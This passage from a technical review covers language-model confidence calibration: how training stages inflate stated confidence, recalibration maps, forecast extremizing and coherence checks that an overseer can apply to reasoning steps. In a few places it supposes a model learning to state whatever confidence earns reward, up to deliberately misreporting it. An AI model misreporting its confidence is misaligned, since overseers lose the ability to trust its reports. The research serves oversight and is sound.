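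RLVR lowered ECE in these experiments because accuracy rose while confidence stayed close to its ceiling. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) started from a model with more room to become overconfident. During RLVR, Qwen3-8B's average confidence on AIME problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its overconfidence, measured by a version of ECE that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

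Ma and colleagues also argue that without a term that encourages variety, the best policy puts all its probability on a single correct response. However, any mixture of correct responses earns the same reward, so a policy can also be optimal without collapsing onto one response.

RLVR can also inflate stated confidence if confident responses are right more often. Suppose half of a model's responses state 90% confidence and are right 60% of the time, while the other half state 50% and are right 40% of the time. On average, confidence is 70% and accuracy is 50%. If training gradually replaces the second kind of response with the first, confidence reaches 90% but accuracy only 60%, so the gap between them grows from 20 points to 30. Ma and colleagues prove a general version, in which improving an overconfident model's accuracy conflicts with calibrating it. Their proof does not account for the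 rise in accuracy, so in practice the gap widens only if confidence rises faster than accuracy.

Training may also affect confidence on individual steps in another way, because the number can change what the model writes next. By Theron's threshold, inserted doubt helps Llama-3.1-8B only when a step is more than 59% likely to be wrong. RLVR would therefore reward this model for writing 95% confidence instead of 10% after a step that was 50% likely to be wrong.

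### How each kind of training changes confidence during reasoning

In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems. They trained the first by supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions from a larger model, and the second by reinforcement learning with a reward for right answers. They trained the third by distillation, in which it wrote its own solutions and the larger model supplied target probabilities for every token.

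Their measure of confidence is the average of −ln p over the k most probable next tokens. It is high when one token has nearly all the probability, because −ln p is then large for the others. With k = 2, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give 2.3, while two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.7. They tested whether this measure, taken before any reasoning, could predict which problems the model would solve. They also tested whether it could identify good solutions afterwards, by counting votes for the answer from only the most confident 10% of solutions. The table shows averages over four sets of problems.

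| Training | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, all solutions vote | Accuracy, most confident 10% vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original chat model | 0.59 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.53 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.32 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| Distillation | 0.64 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

After reinforcement learning, the model was more confident before attempting problems it would fail than before attempting those it would solve. That confidence is still informative, since reversing the ranking would turn its AUROC of 0.32 into 0.68. The model's confidence in its finished solutions was useful without reversal and raised accuracy by 5.4 points. The losses in the other two rows are harder to interpret, because a vote among a tenth of the solutions can be less accurate than a vote among all of them even if confidence isn't misleading.

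Confidence during the solution also differed by training method. After supervised fine-tuning, correct solutions had higher confidence than incorrect ones most of the way through. Stopping low-confidence solutions early, so that the model used only 30% of its usual tokens, raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems from 18.8% to 26.9%. After reinforcement learning, correct and incorrect solutions had similar confidence at first and separated once the model had settled on an approach. After distillation, correct solutions had higher confidence early on, but incorrect ones had higher confidence by the end. An overseer who used one confidence threshold for every step would therefore make different mistakes with each model.

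These findings all come from one 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics. A model's token probabilities also don't always change in line with its wording. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that fine-tuning on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 made models write more hesitation and self-correction, but those phrases didn't correspond to lower internal confidence. In another comparison, distillation made a model sound more decisive while its token-level confidence fell.

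### Components that raise confidence in wrong answers

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for what causes high confidence in wrong answers in two 3-billion-parameter chat models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2. Each model answered a factual question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99. When the answer was wrong, the researchers replaced it in the conversation with the right one, as if the model had given it. They selected cases where this sharply lowered the model's confidence and traced which parts of the network caused the difference.

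A small group of components, mainly in the middle and later layers, accounted for most of the internal preference for high numbers over low ones. In Qwen, eight of the ten most important components for one question set were also in the top ten for the other two. Cutting 3,000 of the model's more than 500,000 connections removed between 74% and 79% of the preference.

Zhao and colleagues then averaged the difference that the edit made to each of the top ten components, and subtracted a fraction of that average whenever the model rated its confidence. They did this for all questions, including those the model had answered correctly. The table shows results on PopQA, a set of factual questions.

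| Model | Fraction subtracted | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0 | 0.492 | 0.430 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5 | 0.111 | 0.130 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0 | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.146 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.6 | 0.020 | 0.161 |

The last two rows show the limits of this method. Going from 0.5 to 0.6 improved Llama's calibration but worsened its Brier score, so its confidence scores became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The gains were smaller on MMLU, where the best Brier score fell from 0.310 to 0.263 for Qwen and from 0.265 to 0.242 for Llama.

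The components don't seem to detect errors. In a check on Qwen, replacing the model's wrong answer with the right one lowered the internal preference for high numbers by 8.5 units, and replacing it with a different, plausible wrong answer lowered the preference by 7.7. The components apparently respond to whether an answer is the one the model chose, which fits the bias toward a model's own answers that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured. Zhao and colleagues suggest that chat training may have strengthened the bias, but their experiments can't show this because they tested both models only after that training.

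### Two explanations for inflated confidence

One explanation is that a model has a usable estimate of its own accuracy but doesn't express it accurately in the number it writes. The probes described earlier support this, since activations can contain information about accuracy that the stated number lacks. The reinforcement-learning result from Li and colleagues, in which token probabilities helped pick out correct solutions, also supports it. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) uses this idea in a training method. A probe estimates the chance of success from a reasoning model's activations just before the model answers, and a related model then learns to state that estimate in words.

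The other explanation is that training has taught the model to report something else, such as how likely it is to keep its answer or what raters like to read. Leng and colleagues' two runs support this, because changing only the reward model changed the stated confidence. Kumaran's finding that stated confidence predicts commitment better than it predicts correctness also supports it. The components that Zhao and colleagues found fit either explanation. They could be unrelated to correctness because training never connected them to the model's estimate, or because training rewarded high numbers regardless of it.

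Both explanations may be true of the same model, but they imply different results from trying to fix its overconfidence. If the model's internal estimate is just disconnected from what it reports, a modest amount of training on honest confidence numbers should work and carry over to new topics. If the model has learned to report whatever earns a reward, its stated confidence may rise again wherever it is rewarded for being believed, and in the worst case it may misreport deliberately.

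Researchers could compare saved copies of one model from before and after each stage of training, measuring both its stated confidence and how well a probe predicts its accuracy. If stated confidence was already too high before RLHF or RLVR and changed little afterwards, these stages can't be the main cause. If stated confidence rose while the probe predicted accuracy equally well, training changed how the model reports its confidence. If the probe's predictions also got worse, training damaged the model's internal estimate of its accuracy, which neither explanation covers.

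A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use. To check for this, researchers could shift the activations along the direction that tracks accuracy and see whether the model's stated confidence changes. If it doesn't, the model isn't using that information when it states its confidence. They could also train copies of one model with reward models that favour, ignore or penalise confident wording. If stated confidence followed the reward while the probes stayed equally accurate, that would be strong evidence that the models had learned from the reward how much confidence to state. Leng and colleagues have done part of this experiment, since they changed the reward model but didn't probe the activations.

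## Correcting overconfidence after the fact

If a model is right 75% of the time when it states 95%, an overseer who knows this can read its 95% as 75%. Recalibration does this systematically, without changing the model. The overseer collects steps for which the model stated a confidence and the outcome is known, fits a map from stated confidence to observed accuracy, and applies the map to the model's confidence in new steps.

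The overseer should test the map on steps that were not used to fit it. All steps from the same problem should go in the same set, because they tend to succeed or fail together and splitting them between fitting and testing would make the map look better than it is. The map also works only while the model keeps producing its numbers in the same way, which may change if the model gains from being believed.

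### Three ways to fit the map

Platt scaling fits a straight line to log-odds. The log-odds of a probability q are ln(q/(1 − q)), which is 0 at q = 0.5, 2.94 at 0.95, and grows without limit as q approaches 1. The corrected probability is

corrected q = σ(a · ln(q/(1 − q)) + b)

where σ is the logistic function that probes also use. A slope a below 1 pulls reports toward the middle, and the intercept b moves them all up or down. The usual choice is the a and b that minimize the log loss on the labelled steps. Since the log loss is a proper score, this moves the corrected numbers toward the actual frequencies.

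Suppose a model has rated 200 labelled steps. The last three columns show the corrected values from Platt scaling and two other methods.

| Stated | Steps | Share right | Platt | Temperature | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 20 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| 0.80 | 40 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.625 |
| 0.90 | 40 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.625 |
| 0.95 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
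| 0.99 | 20 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.90 |

The best Platt line has a slope of about 0.525 and an intercept of about −0.445. A stated confidence of 0.95 has log-odds of 2.944, which the line maps to 0.525 × 2.944 − 0.445 = 1.10, so the corrected confidence is σ(1.10) = 0.75. A stated confidence of exactly 1 has infinite log-odds, so the overseer has to replace it with something like 0.999 before fitting.

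Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a single number T, which makes it Platt scaling with a slope of 1/T and no intercept. In the example, T is about 2.8. Fitting one number takes little data, but the method leaves 0.5 unchanged and can't move any other report across it. Steps rated 0.60 in the example were right only 40% of the time, yet temperature scaling puts them at 0.54. The error would have been far larger on Gemma's customer-service conversations, where recalibration had to lower 0.95 to 0.34 and temperature scaling couldn't have gone below 0.5.

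Isotonic regression assumes only that accuracy doesn't fall as stated confidence rises. It starts from the share of correct steps at each confidence level and merges neighbouring levels where the higher one has lower accuracy. Steps rated 0.90 were correct less often than steps rated 0.80, so the method pools them and gives both 50/80 = 0.625. It can fit a rising curve of any shape, but with little data it also fits noise. The estimate of 0.90 in the last row comes from 20 steps and has a standard error of about 0.07.

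### What a single map cannot fix

The correction lowers the confidence score to 0.75 for all 80 steps that the model rated 0.95. This matches their accuracy, since 20 of them are wrong. But because all 80 steps still share one score, the correction can't help distinguish the wrong steps from the correct ones.

In Kiyani and colleagues' setting, each accepted error adds 10 to the overseer's loss and each check adds 1. The overseer accepts steps rated above 0.9 and checks those between 0.25 and 0.9. With the model's stated confidence, the overseer accepts the 100 steps rated 0.95 or 0.99, of which 22 are wrong, and checks the other 100, for a total loss of 320. After Platt scaling, every step falls between 0.25 and 0.9, so the overseer accepts no errors but has to check all 200 steps, for a total loss of 200.

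The problem is worse because models use few distinct numbers. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. On one task, the six models without extended reasoning gave a multiple of 5% in 91% of their replies.

That task, LifeEval, measures how confidence responds to difficulty. Each question gives a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses their age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the actual probability for any guess, so the researchers can make a question harder by narrowing the range and changing nothing else. They registered their analysis plan in advance but later switched to scoring LifeEval against the life-table probabilities.

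On the hardest questions, with a range of one year either side, average confidence was 34.2% and the actual probability was 9.6%. On the easiest, with a range of 20 years, average confidence was 80.5% and the actual probability was 92.0%. The models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists call the hard-easy effect in people. One explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so it varies less than accuracy does as difficulty changes.

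A single map could correct those two averages. A Platt line with a slope of 2.26 and an intercept of −0.76 takes 34.2% to 9.6% and 80.5% to 92.0%. This works only because the hard and easy questions received different confidence levels. Claude Haiku 3 averaged 80% confidence and hardly adjusted it for difficulty, while its guesses had a 53% chance of being right. A single map would move nearly all its reported confidence levels to about 53%, far too high for the one-year questions and far too low for the 20-year ones.

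Reasoning models did much better. The correlation between their confidence and the actual probability averaged 0.94, compared with 0.48 for the others, and their average ECE on LifeEval was 0.04, compared with 0.15. But in life expectancy tasks, the difficulty is plain from the question. It may be harder for a model to detect that a line of algebra is the kind it often gets wrong.

The same problem arises when an overseer fits a map on one kind of task and uses it on another. In a comparison they had not preregistered, Michael and colleagues found that most models were underconfident on science questions and reading comprehension but overconfident on logic puzzles from a law-school entrance test. A map fitted to the science questions would raise confidence on the logic puzzles and make the overconfidence worse. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) likewise found that GPT-4o's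 confidence was less sensitive to difficulty than people's, even with a prompting method that narrowed the gap.

An overseer can fit a separate calibration map for each subject or each position in a solution, or add a difficulty term to Platt scaling. Each group then needs its own labelled steps, and the overseer must be able to tell which group a new step belongs to. No reference table lists the difficulty of reasoning steps, so it has to be estimated from the text.

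### Corrections that take the reasoning into account

Process reward models already take the problem and the solution so far as input, so they are a natural place for such a correction. Park and colleagues showed that these models' scores greatly overstate the chance that a solution will end in the right answer. Temperature scaling, isotonic regression and histogram binning (replacing each score with the success rate of its bin) often helped with weak solvers, where the scores were too high nearly everywhere, but these methods usually failed on the harder AIME problems.

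Park and colleagues instead retrained a small part of the process reward model on rollouts from 500 MATH problems. Two steps with the same original score can then get different corrected scores, depending on the problem and how far the solution has progressed. For each partial solution, the retrained model estimates the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of the chance of success. The 10% quantile is a cautious estimate, because the true chance should fall below it only one time in ten.

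The method is called quantile regression. If r is the prediction for quantile β and s is the share of rollouts that succeeded, the loss is

β · max(0, s − r) + (1 − β) · max(0, r − s)

For β = 0.1, predicting 0.2 too high gives a loss of 0.18 and predicting 0.2 too low gives a loss of 0.02, which pushes the prediction down until it is too high only about a tenth of the time. This cautious estimate, the 10% quantile, is useful for choosing how many attempts to make at a problem. If the median estimate of the success rate is 0.5, seven attempts should give a 99% chance of at least one success. If the 10% quantile is 0.2, a cautious system would make 21 attempts for the same chance.

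On MATH, ECE for the median estimate fell from 0.28 to 0.09 with the weakest solver, Llama-3.2-1B, but only from 0.10 to 0.09 with Qwen2.5-7B, where the scores were already fairly accurate. On AIME, it fell below 0.10 for all six solvers, although the training problems were easier. These figures are low partly because the solvers rarely succeeded. Llama-3.2-1B got 0.4% of its AIME attempts right, so scoring every solution near zero would give a very low ECE without identifying any promising solutions.

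Quantile regression requires developers to choose the quantiles before training, and because the model learns each one separately, its 90% quantile can be below its 50% quantile. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) avoids both problems with conditional optimal transport. Optimal transport looks for the map that turns one distribution into another while moving the values as little as possible, measured by squared distance. For single numbers, this map always preserves their order, so the lowest tenth of one distribution goes to the lowest tenth of the other. The map therefore gives every quantile at once.

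"Conditional" means the map depends on the process reward model's activations for the partial solution. The method trains a network to represent a curve whose slope never falls and uses that slope as the map, so a higher quantile can't get a lower value. The table shows ECE for three of the six solvers, all with the same process reward model.

| Solver | MATH: original | MATH: quantile regression | MATH: transport | AIME: original | AIME: quantile regression | AIME: transport |
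|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.42 |

The MATH columns make both corrections look better than they are because they include the problems used for training. The AIME problems were all new, and on those the error stayed large for the two stronger solvers. Nearly all of it was overestimation, so an overseer who accepted the corrected scores on hard problems would still trust these solvers far too much.

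The table doesn't show that transport beats the method of Park and colleagues. Its quantile-regression column comes from a simpler version of their method, which adds a single layer on top of the process reward model, and the two papers report different errors even for the uncorrected scores. Transport needs a process reward model that ranks solutions well. With a weaker one, ReasonEval, transport raised the mean squared error for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH from 0.14 to 0.22.

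### When forecasts should move away from 0.5

People who combine forecasts of world events often need the opposite correction. The average of many forecasts tends to be too close to 0.5, and pushing it outward, which is called extremizing, improves its score. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, used the formula

corrected p = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

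which is Platt scaling with slope a and no intercept. Values of a above 1 extremize.

It helps partly because probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1. If the best forecast is 0.9, a forecaster can be at most 0.1 too high but as much as 0.9 too low, so random errors pull the average forecast toward 0.5. The median is mostly unaffected.

The other reason is that forecasters hold different pieces of evidence, and each makes a cautious forecast because they might be missing something. Suppose an event starts at even odds and five forecasters each have one independent piece of evidence that raises it to 0.6, or odds of 1.5 to 1. Someone who knew all five pieces would multiply the odds to get 1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6 to 1, a probability of 0.88. Every forecaster was calibrated, yet their average of 0.6 is too low. If all five had the same piece of evidence, 0.6 would be correct. The best exponent to apply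 to the odds is therefore 5 when the evidence is independent and 1 when it is shared.

Baron and colleagues estimated the exponent from 80 questions in a forecasting tournament. For forecasters who rated themselves as less expert on a question, the best exponent for the average was 3.08, which improved the Brier score from 0.196 to 0.139. For those who rated themselves as more expert, it was 2.43, which improved the score from 0.187 to 0.148. Experts should need less correction if they are missing less evidence. In both groups, the median needed less correction than the average but still benefited from it, which fits the second reason because random error alone shouldn't affect the median. The improved scores are somewhat optimistic because the exponents were fitted to the same questions.

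*Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) developed a related formula for combining forecasts, also with a single parameter. The formula beat several widely used methods on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 experts.

Samples from one model usually don't meet the condition about evidence, because they share the same training and the same text. If an overseer asks a model ten times whether a step is valid and gets 0.8 each time, extremizing would count the same evidence repeatedly. The overseer can reduce random error in the samples by taking the median. Extremizing makes more sense if the model gathers separate evidence for each sample, for example by running separate searches or using different tools.

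### How the AIA Forecaster used statistical correction

The AIA Forecaster, a system from the investment firm Bridgewater, works this way. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes ten agents running OpenAI's o3 model that each search the news independently and estimate the probability of an event. A supervisor agent looks for disagreements, runs further searches to settle them, and changes the average only when it is highly confident in the change. Platt scaling with a fixed slope of √3 ≈ 1.73 then pushes the result away from 0.5. The slope comes from earlier theoretical work, so it isn't tuned to the test questions. It moves 0.6 to 0.67 and 0.95 to 0.994, whereas the map fitted to the 200 steps lowered 0.95 to 0.75.

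Alur and colleagues say this correction is needed because language models hedge. When asked whether a 14-year-old swimming record would survive another month, o3 reasoned that the chance was above 99% in any given week, then cut its forecast from 98% to 97% to allow for unknowns. They suspect that RLHF causes the hedging, though it seems to have the opposite effect when models rate their own answers. They don't test this, and some of the gain could arise because the agents had different evidence, not because they hedged. Applying the correction to single forecasts would help separate the two explanations, because a single forecast doesn't pool evidence from several agents.

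The gains on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a standard test of AI forecasting, were modest but mattered for the comparison with people. One forecast per question had a Brier score of 0.1182, and averaging ten lowered it to 0.1140. Adding the supervisor without scaling brought the score to 0.1125, and Platt scaling brought it to 0.1076. It isn't clear whether the 0.1076 also includes the supervisor, so scaling itself lowered the score by either 0.0049 or 0.0064.

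They also fitted the map to data. Platt scaling scored 0.1071 when fitted to the other questions in the same set and 0.1104 when fitted to a different set of forecasting questions, so about half of the improvement disappeared. Isotonic regression went from 0.1097 to 0.1134 and lost almost all of its advantage over no correction. A more flexible map fits more of the detail in the questions used to fit it, and less of that detail carried over to other questions.

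The superforecasters' median on the same questions scored 0.1110. The AIA Forecaster's 0.1076 is slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.15). Without scaling, the system would have been slightly behind. A fair comparison should correct the human forecasts too, and Alur and colleagues report that their system stayed ahead even when the superforecasters' forecasts were scaled with the slope that suited them best. The human median came from an average of only eight superforecasters per question.

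Prediction markets were harder to match. On 1,610 forecasts about politics, economics and technology, the AIA Forecaster scored 0.126 and the market price 0.111. A weighted average of the two, with about two thirds of the weight on the price, scored 0.106, so the system's forecasts contained some information that the price did not. All these results come from o3, an early 2025 model that is now well behind the best models, so they are a poor guide to how AI forecasters compare with people or markets at the end of 2026.

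## Consistency checks between related steps

Recalibration needs steps with known outcomes, and often there are none. An overseer can still compare a model's answers to related questions. Suppose a model gives a step a 0.9 chance of being valid and, when asked separately, gives the same step a 0.25 chance of being faulty. The two numbers should add up to 1 but add up to 1.15, so the overseer can tell that at least one is wrong without knowing whether the step is valid.

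### Why inconsistent probabilities are worse

In 1937, Bruno de Finetti gave a betting argument for keeping related probabilities consistent. The argument treats each probability as the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the statement is true. Suppose a model assigns 0.90 to "valid" and 0.25 to "faulty" for the same step. A bettor who sells the model both tickets collects 1.15, pays out 1 whichever statement is true, and keeps 0.15. A set of bets that makes a profit in every outcome is called a Dutch book. De Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is coherent, meaning it allows no Dutch book, exactly when it fits some probability distribution over the possible outcomes.

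*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures incoherence by the largest guaranteed profit per unit staked, which is 0.15/2 = 0.075 here. This is also the distance between the probabilities and coherence. Moving each by 0.075 gives 0.825 and 0.175, which add up to 1, and smaller moves would not be enough.

Incoherence also increases a model's loss under a proper scoring rule, even though the model doesn't take bets. The table shows the total Brier loss on the two statements.

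| | Original: 0.9 and 0.25 | Repaired: 0.825 and 0.175 |
|---|---|---|
| The step is valid | 0.0725 | 0.0613 |
| The step is faulty | 1.3725 | 1.3613 |

The repaired pair has a lower loss in both cases. More generally, Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) prove in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* that, for any continuous, strictly proper rule, every incoherent set of forecasts has a coherent alternative with a lower total loss in every possible outcome. Under such a rule, no other set does at least as well as a coherent set in every outcome.

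The proof is geometric. Each possible outcome is a list of zeros and ones, and the coherent forecasts are the weighted averages of those lists. They form a convex shape with the outcomes at its corners. An incoherent forecast lies outside the shape, and the nearest point in the shape is closer to every corner than the forecast is. Under the Brier score, the loss is the squared distance to the corner for the actual outcome, so the nearest point has a lower loss whatever happens. Other proper scoring rules have different measures of distance with the same property. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) extends the theorem to scores that aren't sums over the separate events.

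The guarantee covers only the total loss. If the step is valid, the repair raises the loss on the first number from 0.010 to 0.031 and lowers the loss on the second from 0.063 to 0.031. An overseer who uses only the first number would then be better off without the repair. The total loss also falls by only 0.011, whether or not the step is valid, so a model that was badly wrong about the step is still badly wrong afterwards.

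### Ten checks with a common measure

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) turned these ideas into a test for models that forecast world events. A language model takes a question, such as whether a candidate will win an election, and writes logically related questions to go with it, forming a question tuple. Another model call rejects tuples whose questions aren't related as intended. The forecaster then answers each question separately, and its answers have to satisfy one of ten conditions. In the table, F(A) is the probability the forecaster gives to A, and the last column applies each condition to reasoning steps.

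| Check | Condition | Example with steps |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | F(A) + F(not A) = 1 | Step 3 is valid; step 3 is faulty |
| Paraphrase | F(A) = F(B) if they mean the same | The same claim in two wordings |
| Consequence | F(A) ≤ F(B) if A implies B | Steps 1–5 are all valid; steps 1–3 are all valid |
| And | F(A and B) is at most the smaller of F(A) and F(B), and at least F(A) + F(B) − 1 | Two lemmas are both right |
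| Or | F(A or B) is at least the larger of F(A) and F(B), and at most their sum | At least one of two lemmas is right |
| And-or | F(A) + F(B) = F(A or B) + F(A and B) | The two lemmas, combined both ways |
| But | F(A or B) = F(A) + F(B and not A) | An error in step 1 or 2; an error in step 1; an error in step 2 only |
| Conditional | F(A) × F(B given A) = F(A and B) | Step 1; step 2 given step 1; both |
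| Double conditional | The same with three events | Three successive steps; all three |
| Expected evidence | F(A) = F(A given B) F(B) + F(A given not B) (1 − F(B)) | Final success, split by whether step 3 is valid |

To compare violations of different checks, Paleka and colleagues imagine a bettor who may change each probability F to a new value p. The bettor earns ln(p/F) if the statement turns out true and ln((1 − p)/(1 − F)) if it turns out false, which is the improvement in the log score. The violation is the largest profit that the bettor can guarantee in every logically possible outcome. For a step called valid with probability F and faulty with probability G, it is

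V = −2 ln( √(F(1 − G)) + √((1 − F)G) )

With F = 0.9 and G = 0.25, the two square roots are √0.675 ≈ 0.822 and √0.025 ≈ 0.158. They add up to 0.980, so V ≈ 0.041. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed when V is 0.01 or above, which is about the violation for answers of 0.5 and 0.6. The model's answers about this step fail the check, with a violation about four times the threshold.

The measure penalizes the same gap more heavily near certainty. Answers of 0.5 and 0.6 sum to 0.1 more than 1, and answers of 0.89 and 0.01 sum to 0.1 less, but the second pair has the larger violation, 0.057. This suits an overseer who accepts steps only at high confidence, where a small difference in probability is a large relative difference in the error rate.

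### Checking step confidence against on-track confidence

The double conditional check applies to a chain of steps. Three steps at 0.9 each should give an on-track confidence of about 0.73, as in the earlier example. A report of 0.85 fails the check, with a violation of about 0.023. Reports between 0.73 and about 0.81 would pass, because the threshold allows for some noise.

This check works only if the confidence given for each step is conditional on the earlier steps being valid. Otherwise, as Theron notes, on-track confidence only has to be no higher than the confidence in the weakest step. The difference is large in long chains. Twenty steps at 0.95 give an on-track confidence of 0.36 on the conditional reading. On the unconditional reading, anything from 0 to 0.95 is coherent, so the check would catch almost nothing. The weakest-step limit applies to both readings, so a model that rates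 one step at 0.6 and the whole chain at 0.8 is inconsistent.

An overseer who has only unconditional figures can still multiply them as a first guess. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, defend this kind of default for mathematical estimates, provided it is dropped when someone notices a connection. Their example is the number of pairs x and x + 1 that are both prime. Multiplying the two chances suggests infinitely many such pairs, until someone notices that one of the two numbers is always even. Two steps of a solution may likewise rest on the same lemma, so an on-track figure that differs from the product of unconditional figures is a reason to ask how the steps are connected, not evidence of incoherence.

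Coherence also sets a lower limit on confidence in a conclusion. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) builds on a classical result that doubt about the conclusion of a valid argument should not exceed the sum of the doubts about its premises. If a conclusion follows from twenty premises rated at 0.99 each, confidence in it should be at least 1 − 20 × 0.01 = 0.80. There is no matching upper limit, because a conclusion can be true even when the argument for it is bad.

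Theron's experiment shows how a model can nearly pass the product check for the wrong reason. Qwen2.5-7B had a gap of about 9 points, while the other three models gave on-track figures only 0.6 to 1.7 points above the product. Their gaps were smaller because their step confidences, and therefore the product, were closer to 100%, not because they tracked accumulated risk better.

### Success forecasts should not drift

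On-track confidence should fall as a solution gets longer, since every new step adds a risk of error, but a success forecast should have no such trend. Raghu and colleagues point out that the true chance of success is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value is always its current value. Suppose an agent is about to check whether a file exists. It would forecast success at 0.8 if the file exists and 0.3 if it doesn't, and it gives the file a 0.6 chance of existing. Its forecast now should be 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6. A lower forecast would be inconsistent, because the agent would already expect to raise it after checking.

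*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano et al., 2024) states the principle that no estimator should be able to predict its own errors.

An overseer can test for drift without knowing any outcomes by comparing the average forecast across many runs at, say, step 5 and step 20. Runs that end before step 20 should still count in the later average, using their last forecast. Otherwise that average covers only the longest runs, which are probably the hardest.

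The web-search agents that Li, Yu and colleagues studied seem to fail this test. Their average confidence fell by 12 points between the middle and the end of a run, which suggests that the earlier forecasts were too high, although nobody knows where the middle is until the run is over. The fall also understates the overconfidence, because confidence was still far above the success rate at the end. If confidence had stayed at its midpoint level, it would have shown no drift but ended even further above the success rate.

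Upward and downward drifts can also cancel in an average. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, therefore test whether the current belief predicts the direction of the next change. They fit the line

change in belief = β₁ × current belief + β₀

and use the slope β₁ as the score. For a forecaster without predictable errors it should be about zero. A positive slope means that high beliefs tend to rise further and low ones to fall further.

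He et al. tested six models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, debates about values, and decisions on whether to accept academic papers. A judge model read each piece of reasoning and estimated the belief it expressed. The slope was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups in which the model reasoned step by step. It averaged 0.037 for forecasting and 0.103 for the debates about values. A slope of 0.1 means that if one belief starts 0.5 higher than another, the gap grows by 0.05 with each reasoning step. Asking the models to think critically barely lowered the average, from 0.075 to 0.072.

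Measurement errors can't easily explain a positive slope. If the judge overestimates a belief by chance, its next estimate will tend to be lower, which pushes the slope below zero. He and colleagues interpret a positive slope as entrenchment, where reasoning moves a model further toward what it already believed. However, a model that starts too cautiously and then moves to a justified level of confidence would produce the same slope. Set-ups with higher scores also had worse Brier scores on questions with known answers, which favours entrenchment, but this is only a correlation.

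### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

Consistency checks would be more useful if forecasters that passed them also tended to be accurate. Paleka and colleagues compared consistency violations with Brier scores across forecasters built on eight models, excluding forecasters that did worse than always answering 0.5. The table shows some of the correlations between Brier scores and the bettor's-profit measure of violations, for questions from forecasting websites and questions written from news articles.

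| Check | Forecasting websites | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| And | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Or | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Only the conditional check had a correlation above 0.9, and only on one set of questions. The two conditional checks did best overall, which is encouraging for chains of steps because these checks have the same form as the product rule. But the sample of forecasters was small, and part of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. Negation, the easiest check to run, had a correlation of the opposite sign on the news questions.

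The models tested were from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the measured levels of inconsistency are out of date. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed more than half of its negation checks.

Andrews and Sarkar tested fifteen models in 2026, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model received 60 days of a stock's returns and gave probabilities for 14 events about the next day's return, each in a separate session. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. For a statement and its negation, that would correspond to probabilities adding up to 1.004 and 1.40. The models' rankings by incoherence and by Brier score had a correlation of 0.91, although the Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Some models' training data may have included the actual returns, which would lower both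 their incoherence and Brier scores and could explain part of the correlation.

Random variation wasn't the main cause of the incoherence. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five repetitions for 95% of questions, and averaging its answers helped only a little. It was less coherent on questions that linked two stocks or two days. Notes irrelevant to the forecast, such as a remark that the user's phone battery was at 70%, also made it less coherent, and some raised its incoherence about tenfold.

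Violations may also help locate gaps in a model's knowledge. Dragonevskiy tested the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on simple facts, using negations and two question formats. The median violation was zero for capital cities and for who is older than whom, but 0.43 for which mountain is higher and 0.48 for which river is longer. This suggests that an overseer could examine a step more closely when a pair of answers is inconsistent. However, the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 had almost no violations on any of these topics.

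### Forcing consistency on a forecaster

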